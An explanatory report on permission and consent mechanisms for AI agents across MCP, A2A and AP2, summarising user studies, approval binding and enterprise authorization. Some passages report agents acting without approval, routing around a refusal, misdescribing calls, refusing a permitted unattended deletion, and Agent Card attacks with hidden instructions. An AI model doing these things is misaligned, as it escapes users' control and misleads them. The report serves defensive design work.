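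The claim is too broad if it covers everything an agent does. Whether an agent attempts a deletion depends on the model, as the test runs show, but the access token and the server's code can still block the attempt. A server that refuses to delete data without a person's approval protects that data in any host that relays the person's answer faithfully, whatever the host's default settings.

Those who blame the protocol also have a good reply: hosts can have these defaults only because MCP permits them. A host that never asks the user departs from a SHOULD but can still conform. A server can't make up for such a host, because MCP gives it no way to find out whether the user has already approved a call. The server's developer has to ask users twice, refuse calls they have approved, or trust the host. The QGIS developers chose to trust the host, which would be a mistake with 32 of the 41 hosts.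 No host can solve this alone, because MCP messages lack a field for recording approval, and both hosts and servers would have to support it.

Yao's group proposes such a field, a capability that a host declares if it obtains human approval. Servers could then refuse a destructive action only when nobody had been asked. A dishonest or badly written host could declare the capability falsely, but servers already take the same risk when they accept an answer to an elicitation form.

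Changing the SHOULD to a MUST would be simpler, but if the rule covered every call, users would have to approve even harmless ones such as weather lookups. Limiting it to destructive calls would require hosts to know which calls those are, and the labels are often missing or wrong. Developers also break binding rules, as Zhou and colleagues' tests of OAuth servers showed.

A MUST could still change the default behavior, which accounts for most of the gap. Twelve of the 16 agent SDKs already have an approval option or a hook, so their maintainers would mostly need to turn it on by default. The MCP project could even act without amending the specification, since 81.1% of the applications that Majeed and colleagues classified use one of its official SDKs. It could make those SDKs block tool calls until the developer supplies a function to approve them. A developer could write a function that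 approves everything, but that would be a deliberate choice.

### Agents that work without a person present

Developers of autonomous agents have a different objection. They argue that a prompt is the wrong safeguard for software meant to work alone, because an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. When the researchers ran Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused to delete the note, even though the deletion was the whole task. That default can make an overnight job useless. Crush automatically approves calls in such runs, which can make them dangerous.

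A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, so nobody has to judge each call. VS Code skips its approval prompt for servers that run in one. If an agent drops a disposable copy of a database by mistake, the developer can make another. The 60.7% figure counts pairs in which no person decides. It does not measure danger, because some operators will have made the deletion harmless by other means.

This argument is strong for code and files on a machine the operator controls, but much weaker for tools that act elsewhere. A sandbox around the agent can't restore a deleted production database on a remote server or recall a sent email. Majeed and colleagues cite a study by Stein of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

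An operator can withhold permission to delete or leave a deletion tool off the allow list. A server's developer can also have the tool return only a preview of what it would delete, so that a person can carry out the deletion later.

With the July 2026 version of elicitation, a connection no longer has to stay open while a question waits for an answer. An agent could ask at midnight for approval to delete a database, then delete it after its user approves in the morning. In August, the Agentic AI Foundation published an article about using this version for agents that wait for an operator.

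Developers have to allow for how long people take to reply when they set the expiry of `requestState`. The specification recommends a short expiry, but a server that sets it to ten minutes will reject an answer that arrives the next morning. The host also has to show the question to the user, and 26 of the 32 open-source hosts without an approval step don't show elicitation requests by default.

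## What people do when an agent asks for permission

A host that asks before a deletion follows MCP's recommendation, but the user may click "Allow" without reading the prompt. Even a careful user may approve a description that doesn't match the tool call. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how people answer permission prompts, but the evidence on mismatched descriptions comes mainly from simulations and language models.

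### The forms a prompt can take

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research proposals and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Where an agent had permission settings, they connected it to a test Gmail account or a folder, gave it small tasks under each setting, and then tried to take the access away. Current products ask in roughly five ways:

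| Form | What one answer covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One call | A single call, as shown | ChatGPT's chat mode |
| One session | Later actions of the same kind in that session | Claude Cowork, for deleting files in a folder |
| Always allow | Every later call to the same tool | Claude's chatbot |
| Standing rules | Every call that matches a rule set in advance | Claude Code |
| A model decides | Whatever the reviewing model accepts | Codex, with automatic review on |

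Some products let the user do more than accept or refuse a request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which lets a user edit a call's parameters before approving it. The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished changes.

A setting's name can be misleading. Michael and Roesner saw Claude's chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's log showed the MCP request marked as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times. A draft is easy to discard, so this did little harm. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to ensure it.

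Taking permission back was also difficult. A new Claude Cowork session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them, and the researchers found no way to revoke them inside the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode asked first.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and a reviewing model they can barely see or control. Products are moving towards the model. Anthropic has made automatic review the default in Claude Code, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) note in *Approve What, Exactly?*

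### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of working faster.

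Respondents reported paying more attention to riskier requests. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrative access. This supports asking less often about harmless actions. However, these answers are self-reported and may overstate how careful respondents are. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, far fewer said they read the requests carefully.

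Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. This could reflect fatigue, but most of the requests may have been reasonable, so an approval is hard to interpret. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. A person who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object to that one file or to any plan that needs the password, and an ordinary "Deny" button doesn't distinguish between them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that sends a blocked agent the reason and an instruction not to try the same operation by an equivalent route, but this works only if the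 agent follows the instruction.

### Rules that people write in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

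One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and participants decided on the other ten. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
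|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the model-review group's rate, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

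The rules themselves caused little of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the agent asked them about most decisions during the day. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach. Participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never".

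An approval isn't necessarily a mistake. A traveller may want $12 insurance even if nobody asked the agent to buy it. But the rule writers also approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. The study doesn't show why they approved more than the others did. It was also a short simulation with no real money or data at stake, and the four categories were broad. Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

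Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company that evaluates its permission prompts by asking users how they feel could miss the difference in protection.

Automatic review did well in this experiment, removing eight prompts per person with a small drop in blocking. However, the model made only one set of 18 decisions, and it sent all seven overreach actions to the participants. If a model wrongly allows an action, the user cannot refuse it.

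### Options with limits built in

Yan's participants may have chosen "ask" because a rule about all spending or all deletion was too broad to commit to. ConLeash, a program that sits between the host and its MCP servers, offers narrower choices. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to search a sales folder for prices. If the user chooses an ordinary "Always allow", the same tool could later search their whole home directory without a prompt. ConLeash instead lets the user allow searches of only the current file or only the folder, and asks again if a later search goes outside that limit.

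For each tool call, ConLeash uses a language model to identify what the tool reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. It then applies fixed logical rules to check whether an earlier approval covers all four. Users can also set absolute limits in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to strangers, and ConLeash blocks calls that break them.

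Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose "Always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. Because of their earlier choices, 41.9% of the agent's calls ran without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. People seem much more willing to give lasting permission when they can limit it.

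A researcher watched every session by video, which may have made participants more careful than usual. Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they use "Always allow" to get rid of prompts, but during the test they seldom chose it with the ordinary interface. Li and colleagues report which permissions participants granted, but not how often participants refused a call that crossed a limit. If they behaved like Yan's participants, they would have approved many of the extra prompts.

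The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these and Claude Code's automatic review caught 6, while a standing approval for the tool would have blocked none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's definition of a limit. Claude Code's automatic review checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. In one session it allowed an agent working on one project to delete a folder in another, since deleting a local file is an ordinary operation.

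### Predicting what the user would say

Software could also learn a person's preferences and answer permission requests for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an assistant should share in a range of imagined situations. Their model combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people and predicted the rest with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.9% when the model had no history for a person, and answers from one to four earlier requests raised that by 10.8%. Limiting the model to high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left some requests undecided.

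A model that is 85.1% accurate is wrong on about one request in seven, which is tolerable for sharing a home city but not for sharing a passport number. The study covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show whether a model could predict decisions about payments or deletions. In daily use, the model would also learn from users' clicks. If a tired user has been approving everything, an accurate prediction of the next click will be "yes", even if the user would refuse after reading the request.

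### When the description differs from the action

All these studies assume that the prompt describes the action correctly. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that in many coding agents, the agent itself writes the summary that the user approves. An agent that is mistaken, or that an attacker has taken over, can describe a harmless action and run a different one. These agents lack what Weng calls consent integrity, which requires the software to execute exactly what the user approved.

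Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to protect anyone. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must apply to one exact action. They take the second condition from European payment rules, which tie the code a customer enters to the amount and the payee on the screen. Their test system binds an approval to a call in five steps:

1. The agent sends its call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control.
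2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, with full file paths and every recipient listed, and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. The gateway builds the approval card from this standard form. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, their phone signs the digest.
5. The gateway runs its own stored copy of the call, once, and ignores any later version from the agent.

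In the researchers' tests, this stopped every attempt to swap the call after approval or to use an approval twice. Both kinds of attempt always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session. Of the eight released agent runtimes where the researchers could check the binding, four allowed the call to change after approval.

Binding doesn't help if the user approves a misleading card, so the researchers tested the card separately. They had 15 language models act as approvers for a set of harmful and harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%.

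No people took part. An accurate card also helps only approvers who use it, and simulated approvers who believed the agent's explanation let through 54% of attacks with or without the card. Yan's participants saw accurate, plain descriptions and still approved much of the overreach. Fatigue also remains a problem. Even though the gateway limited the number of prompts, a simulated approver eventually gave in to an agent's repeated requests 45% to 60% of the time.

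The effect of an exact call can also change before it runs. Suppose a user approves deleting all inactive accounts when there are 12, but there are 300 by the time the agent acts. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and proposes trying out risky actions first, then asking the user to approve the result. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval works once and lapses if the relevant facts change. For example, if someone approves a supplier's invoice and the company then blocks that supplier, the agent can no longer use the approval to pay.

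Even a correct and current approval covers only one step, and several permitted steps can together do something the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that shows the reviewer what the next action would complete, given the steps before it.

### What a protocol would have to carry

Much of this depends on interface design. Without any change to MCP, a host's developer can reduce the number of prompts, offer narrower options, show which permissions are active and tell users when a model is deciding for them. ConLeash already works with existing servers. A specification could require a "Revoke" button, but it couldn't ensure that users read the prompts.

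Other remedies need information that hosts don't currently get. MCP has no standard way to mark which argument in a tool call is the recipient, the file path or the amount. ConLeash therefore needs a language model to interpret each call, which takes 4.69 seconds without stored results and causes some unnecessary prompts. Yan built a similar classifier, separate from the experiment, that sorts tools by their descriptions. It would have missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. If servers marked these arguments in a standard way, hosts could build accurate cards and apply narrow rules more reliably. A dishonest server could still mark them wrongly, as it can with tool annotations.

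Previews also depend on the server, and a host has no standard way to request one or to let the deletion run only if the preview is still correct. The closest proposal is SEP-1862, the draft on checks before a call runs, but it covers a call's labels and not its full effect.

The protocol could also carry proof of what the user approved. The field that Yao's group proposed would indicate to a server that the host asks for human approval, but not which call the person saw. With a digest of the approved call, the server could check that it had received the same call. MCP's `requestState` already allows a similar check, but only when the server asked the question.

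A digest from a dishonest host would prove little unless the user's own device had signed it. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and found that none produces an approval record an outsider can verify. In their experiments, a separate phone gave no measurable extra protection over a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine, but they never simulated an attack on that machine's display. A signature may not be worth the trouble for everyday calls. It matters more when a server's operator may later have to prove that a particular person agreed, which is why some payment protocols use signed mandates.

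## When the employer consents instead of the user

Permission prompts leave the decision to the person using the agent, but at work that person may not be entitled to make it. A customer database belongs to the company, for example, yet under ordinary MCP authorization the employee is the one who approves an assistant's request to read it. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension lets an administrator decide for everyone. The Model Context Protocol project announced in June 2026 that the extension was stable.

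Parecki (2025) had proposed this method a year earlier in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*. Employees would no longer have to connect each service themselves, and administrators could see and control which servers the company used. Parecki works for Okta, which sells login systems to companies. Okta calls the method Cross App Access in *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security*.

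### How an identity provider approves a connection

The extension relies on the company's identity provider, the login system that employees already use for email and other work software. An administrator sets a policy there for which employees may use which MCP servers. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes what happens next:

1. The employee signs in to the host through the identity provider. The client receives an ID token, a signed statement of who the employee is.
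2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for access to one server. The identity provider checks the request against the policy. If the policy allows access, it issues an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed statement that this client may act for this employee at that server.
3. The client presents the ID-JAG to the server's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.
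4. The client attaches the access token to its tool calls, as it would after ordinary consent.

The employee takes part only in the first step. If the policy doesn't allow access, the client gets an error in the second step and never receives a token for that server.

The identity provider never issues the access token itself. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, the draft internet standard behind the extension, leave that to the server's authorization server, which can still refuse the request. The lifetimes below come from the draft's examples and aren't limits:

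| Token | Issuer | Example lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| ID token | Identity provider | 1 hour |
| ID-JAG | Identity provider | 5 minutes |
| Access token | Server's authorization server | 24 hours |

The identity provider can grant fewer scopes than the client requests, and the authorization server can reduce them further. In Claude, Anthropic also lets administrators choose which scopes the client may request and narrow them for particular roles.

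### One employee and three servers

A new marketing employee wants to connect an assistant to a task tracker, a document store and a customer database. The company wants marketing staff to read customer records but not change them.

Under individual consent, the assistant opens the browser three times, and the employee approves a consent screen for each server. On the database's screen, the employee approves both `customers:read` and `customers:write`. If the browser is logged in to the employee's personal account at the document store, the assistant may connect to that account by mistake.

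Under central consent, an administrator has already given the marketing group access to all three servers, with only `customers:read` for the database. The employee logs in once and finds the servers connected. In the background, the client has obtained three ID-JAGs and exchanged each for an access token. If it also requested `customers:write`, the identity provider left that scope out.

Later, the employee asks the assistant to correct a customer's address, and the database server responds that this needs the `customers:write` scope. An employee who gave consent individually could approve the missing scope through step-up authorization. Under the extension, the client isn't supposed to send the employee to the server's consent page, so the employee has to ask the administrator, who can change the policy for the whole group or make an exception.

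| | Individual consent | Central consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can say yes | The employee, for each server | An administrator, for a whole group |
| Who can revoke access | The employee or an administrator, at each service | An administrator, at the identity provider |
| What the employee sees | Three consent screens | One company login |

Claude's settings can blur this distinction. An administrator can leave both methods on for a connector, Anthropic's term for a connection to an MCP server. Claude then tries the identity provider first and asks the employee to sign in individually if that fails. Anthropic offers this fallback so that a fault at the identity provider doesn't lock everyone out. An administrator can make the company's policy final for a connector by requiring it to use the identity provider. Employees can also add personal connectors, which the central policy doesn't cover.

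### How quickly access ends

When an employee leaves, the company can remove their access at the identity provider instead of at every service. According to the Model Context Protocol page, this takes effect immediately across all clients, but that is true only of new ID-JAGs. An access token that a client already holds can keep working, and Anthropic says that existing sessions end when the token expires or someone revokes it.

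With the draft's example lifetimes, the delay could be just over a day. Suppose the identity provider issues an ID-JAG at 9:00 and the administrator removes the employee at 9:01. The client can still exchange the ID-JAG at 9:04 for an access token that lasts until 9:04 the next morning, unless the authorization server checks again or revokes the token.

Shorter access token lifetimes fix most of this without bothering employees. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude keeps a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to get new ID-JAGs silently. If access tokens last an hour, the identity provider can check the policy about once an hour. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* tells administrators they can shorten these lifetimes, but the developer documentation says the MCP server's authorization server sets them. An employer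 may therefore depend on each service to offer a short lifetime.

### What employers gain

The most obvious benefit is that employees see fewer consent prompts. The finance company Ramp told Anthropic it had connected 2,000 employees through Okta with no extra steps for them. If each employee used ten servers, individual consent would require 20,000 approvals.

A central policy can also match access to someone's job. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) repeats an example from the extension's specification, in which engineers get read-only access to source code from their editor, while marketing staff can read and edit internal documents. An Agentic AI Foundation article describes how access can change as employees join, change departments, are promoted and leave. When employees consent individually, someone who moves from finance to marketing may keep a connection to the company's accounts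 for months because nobody remembers to remove it.

The public evidence for these benefits comes mostly from companies that sell or use the products. It shows that setup is easier, but not that administrators grant less access than employees would. An administrator who wants to avoid support requests may approve every scope a server offers.

### What employees lose

With individual consent, one careless approval exposes one person's account. If an administrator wrongly gives `files:delete` to a group of 2,000 people, all of their agents can get that permission. The administrator can correct the mistake in one place, but has to notice it first. WorkOS, which sells login software that supports this method, points out that users can no longer notice something wrong at the consent screen and decline.

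That safeguard may already have been weak, as Yan's experiment suggests. But in a large company, one attentive employee is enough to report an excessive request, and employees can't do that if they never see the screen.

Connecting everything automatically also gives each agent more tools. The Model Context Protocol announcement criticizes individual authorization for keeping most available tools switched off, but that limit was useful for an employee who needs only the task tracker. With central consent, the same employee's agent may start with all three parts of the lethal trifecta. An administrator can prevent this with narrow groups, but has to consider the servers in combination as well as individually.

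Employees may not know what their agents can do. The extension's implementation guide lists five duties for clients, and none is to show employees which scopes the agent holds. An employee who believes the assistant can only read documents may ask it to "clean up" a folder and be surprised when it deletes files. The extension replaces only the consent screen for each server, so the host can still hold the deletion until the employee approves it, but many open-source hosts don't ask for approval by default.

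Removing the screen also means that employees no longer choose an account, so the authorization server has to match the person named in the ID-JAG to one of its own users. The guide recommends using the identity provider's permanent identifier and falling back to the email address for older accounts. WorkOS warns that a careless match by email could let someone into another person's account.

### Which products support it

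Support is growing but still limited. The extension is off by default, and it works only if the client, the server's authorization server and the identity provider all support it.

- **Identity providers.** Okta was the first, and it is still the only one that Anthropic lists for Claude. The Agentic AI Foundation's September article covers the extension in Keycloak, an open-source identity provider.
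- **Hosts.** Anthropic supports it in Claude, Claude Code and Cowork. It was in beta in June and is now generally available on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. Microsoft added a preview to VS Code on 3 June, in which, WorkOS reports, each server has to be opted in separately.
- **Servers.** Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it at launch. Claude's list now also includes Datadog, Notion and Slack. Atlassian described its own support as a private beta when it introduced the feature.

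Ten servers is few compared with the more than 950 in Claude's directory in July, though the ten include some widely used workplace tools. The extension can't help with servers that require no login, because they don't require a token from the client. It also works only if the server already trusts the company's identity provider for logins. In July the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, published a plan to test whether clients and servers from different companies work together. The methods in the plan include this extension.

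### Who authorized what

After an incident, a company needs to find out what an agent did and who allowed it. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* argued in September 2026 that many companies assume they can do this until they try. Duraphe, a software engineer, wrote it for the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals. He credits the extension with turning access into an enforceable decision, but argues that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing and logging, which leaves companies with gaps in accountability and compliance.

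If the marketing employee's assistant deletes a project from the task tracker, an investigator needs records from four different systems. The identity provider may have recorded that the client received permission to edit tasks, and the administrator's console may show who set the policy. The host may have logged the employee's request and any approval, and the tracker may have logged the deletion. These records may have no identifier in common.

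The extension supplies only part of this. Its announcement promises "one auditable trail across every connector", but that trail covers only decisions about access. As WorkOS notes, the extension's security section says the identity provider's view "does not extend to the actual MCP traffic between the MCP Client and Server". From this record, the company can establish that the assistant was allowed to edit tasks, but not that it deleted the project.

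The July 2026 specification partly addresses tracing. A proposal called SEP-414 fixed the names of three fields that can travel with an MCP request, including `traceparent`, which identifies the chain of work a request belongs to. If the host, the server and the services behind it all save this identifier, monitoring software can show the whole chain as one trace. Duraphe's criticism is slightly too broad, because MCP does have a standard way to link records, though it has no standard for what those records must contain. The fields are optional and don't identify who authorized a call. An outside company that runs the tracker may also keep its logs private.

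MCP's older logging feature doesn't create a record of authority either. It lets servers send log messages to clients, which helps developers find faults. In July the Agentic AI Foundation reported a proposal to deprecate it in favour of a program's ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software.

Developers could connect more of the records by using the unique identifier that every ID-JAG must already carry. If the authorization server saved that identifier with the access token it issued, and the tracker logged the token used for each call, an investigator could trace the deletion back to the identity provider's decision. The host would still have to record whether the employee approved the call.

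Even then, the records might not show which agent acted. An ID-JAG identifies the employee and the client application, but one application can run several agents for the same employee. The draft has an optional `act` field for the actor, but leaves the rules for using it to later extensions. Parecki and colleagues warn against using the client's identity in place of the actor's.

MCP's maintainers know about these problems. Their March 2026 roadmap listed audit trails among the difficulties companies faced, but described work on those difficulties as the least defined of four priorities. In August they made agent identity and delegation a priority, including ways for an agent to give another agent narrower authority than its own. A working group on agent identity is now forming. According to the MCP roadmap, the group may also take up a way for clients to show whether a person is present,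 but that is still under discussion.

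## Delegation between agents and in payments

Even a central login may not show which of an employee's agents acted. The record can also lose the employee's name and limits each time an agent passes work to another. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for these handovers. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) let an agent spend a person's money, and they specify the person's limits much more precisely than A2A or MCP does.

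### How an A2A agent describes itself

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Techzine. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May. An MCP client calls a named function, while an A2A client describes a job in ordinary language and lets the other agent decide how to do it.

An agent publishes an Agent Card so that others can find it, usually at a fixed path on its website. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the card gives the agent's name and address and describes each of its skills. The `securitySchemes` field lists the ways to log in, such as an API key, OAuth or a certificate. An agent MUST authenticate every request according to its declared requirements. But the card's security fields are optional, so an agent that declares none can answer anyone, much like an open MCP server.

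A card can also state which scopes each skill needs. A travel agent's card might require `bookings:write` for booking a flight and no scope for searching. However, A2A requests have no field that names a skill, as noted in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity software for agents. The travel agent therefore has to work out from the message text that the caller wants to book before it can check for the right scope.

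Attackers can also exploit cards. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that work goes to the wrong place. An attacker can also hide instructions in a card's descriptions, which often end up in the calling agent's prompt. A signature lets a client detect changes to the card, but signatures are optional. A valid signature shows who published the card, but the client still has to decide whether to trust that publisher.

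### What the receiving agent learns about the user

In A2A, the receiving agent authenticates the program that calls it, but the login method determines whether it can also identify the person the program works for. If the user consented through OAuth, the token can identify the user. A2A also lets a program log in as itself, in which case the token identifies only the program.

A2A messages have no standard field for identifying the user. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this gap when they connected their assistant to agents that run as separate services. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they explain that teams can define a term such as "active customer" differently, so the answer depends on who is asking. They put the user's identity into `context_id`, a field meant for grouping related messages, and the answering agent reads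 the company's data with that user's token.

This works because Eon controls both agents. Another company's agent wouldn't be built to look for a name in that field, and would have no basis for trusting it. Version 1.0 also discourages clients from inventing their own `context_id` values unless they know how the server will process them. The engineers would choose A2A again, but want a proper place to record who is asking.

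The user's limits have no standard field either. If a user lets an agent read records but not change them, that agent can state the limit in its message to another agent, whose model may follow it, but software can't reliably enforce a limit written as prose. A company's gateway can block the MCP tool `delete_record` by name, but an A2A message asking another agent to "tidy up the old records" contains no tool name to check.

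### A chain of three agents

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to arrange lunch for 40 people for no more than $800. The assistant gives the job to an events agent at another company, which hires a catering agent at a third.

1. The assistant reads the events agent's card, logs in and sends a message. The $800 limit is a phrase in the text. The events agent opens a task, A2A's record of a piece of work, with its own ID.
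2. The events agent logs in to the catering agent with its own credentials and writes a new message. It may repeat the limit, change it or leave it out. The catering agent opens a separate task.
3. The catering agent needs approval for a $300 deposit that the customer won't get back. It sets its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs in a status message.
4. The events agent can answer, negotiate or refuse. It can also set its own task to the same state and so pass the request to the assistant, which can ask the manager.
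5. If the manager agrees, the approval has to travel back to the catering agent.

The catering agent can identify the events agent as its caller. It has no information about the manager or the $800 unless the events agent provides it, and it can't verify that information. The manager's information is also limited, because the events agent writes the status message on its own task and may reword the catering agent's request. If the events agent approves the deposit itself, the manager may never find out.

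A2A standardises the pause for approval, but its working draft leaves the scope, duration and revocation of that approval to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension. Under the draft, an agent MUST NOT treat the pause itself as permission for anything. A credential obtained during one pause also doesn't automatically cover later messages on the same task, so approval of the deposit shouldn't count as approval of the final bill.

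Ghumare advises sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent along the chain can read a credential inside a message. But documentation from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, shows a client putting an access token in the message. This may be acceptable between two agents, but in the lunch example the events agent could read a token meant for the caterer.

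In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (2026), security writer Rod Trent thinks the main unsolved problem is the loss of the user's identity. Trent asks whose token a request carries when it reaches the last system, and says the user's identity is lost at two handovers. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) also argues that agents have no standard way to prove whose authority they are acting on, and proposes signed credentials as a remedy.

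### Attaching limits to a task

AGNTCY has sketched a permission that could travel down such a chain. In its example, an engineer asks one agent to find out why a website's checkout is slow. That agent brings in a specialist, which wants to restart a service called `payments-api`. The permission would record:

- the engineer who approved the action
- both agents, in nested `act` fields
- the ID of the task
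- one action, `restart`, on one named service
- an expiry time, half an hour after the task paused
- a key, so that an agent without it can't use the permission

With such a permission, the server that restarts the service could check the request without trusting either agent's account of it. Nobody issues these permissions yet. AGNTCY's current software lets an administrator allow or block an agent's use of particular tools, or require a person's approval through a notification on their device. These controls apply to the agent in general rather than to a single task.

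AGNTCY also proposes that a caller declare in advance which skill it wants to use and on what. The declaration could only narrow what the caller was already allowed to do, so that an agent couldn't gain authority by claiming it. The receiving agent would still have to compare the declaration with the work it does, since a dishonest caller can declare one thing and ask for another.

Even a complete permission of this kind couldn't ensure that an agent's actions serve the purpose of the job. A server can check that a request restarts `payments-api`, but not whether the restart helps to fix the slow checkout. AGNTCY treats the original objective as context for the person giving approval. In the lunch example, a server could enforce "no more than $800" if the permission stored it as a number, but "something the vegetarians will like" would still require judgement.

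### Signed mandates in AP2

According to AP2's documentation, online payment systems generally assume that a person clicks "buy" on a website they trust, which is no longer true when an agent pays. AP2 replaces the click with mandates, signed records of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy particular goods. A Payment Mandate shows the companies that process the payment that the agent may pay for those goods.

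Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one finished order at one price, while an open mandate sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet. If the user is present, they sign the closed mandates after seeing the order. If the user is absent, they sign open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. Descriptions of version 0.1 use other names. For example, PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes an intent mandate for the request and a cart mandate for the final basket.

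AP2 treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker. The user reads and signs mandates on a screen called the Trusted Surface, which therefore MUST NOT use a language model to communicate or process anything. Companies that verify mandates must do so in ordinary, predictable code, even if they use models elsewhere.

### Shoes under $120 by Friday

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to buy running shoes for less than $120 by Friday, and then gets on with other things.

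1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists allowed shops and acceptable items, and the Payment Mandate sets the budget and names the user's card. Both contain the agent's public key and expire on Friday night.
2. The user reads these limits on the Trusted Surface and signs.
3. On Wednesday the agent finds a pair for $112 at an allowed shop, which sends back a signed copy of the order.
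4. The agent creates closed mandates tied to a digest of that order, and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks the closed Payment Mandate against the user's budget. If it fits, the provider releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks that the closed Checkout Mandate matches the order it signed and the user's limits on shops and items. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.
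7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

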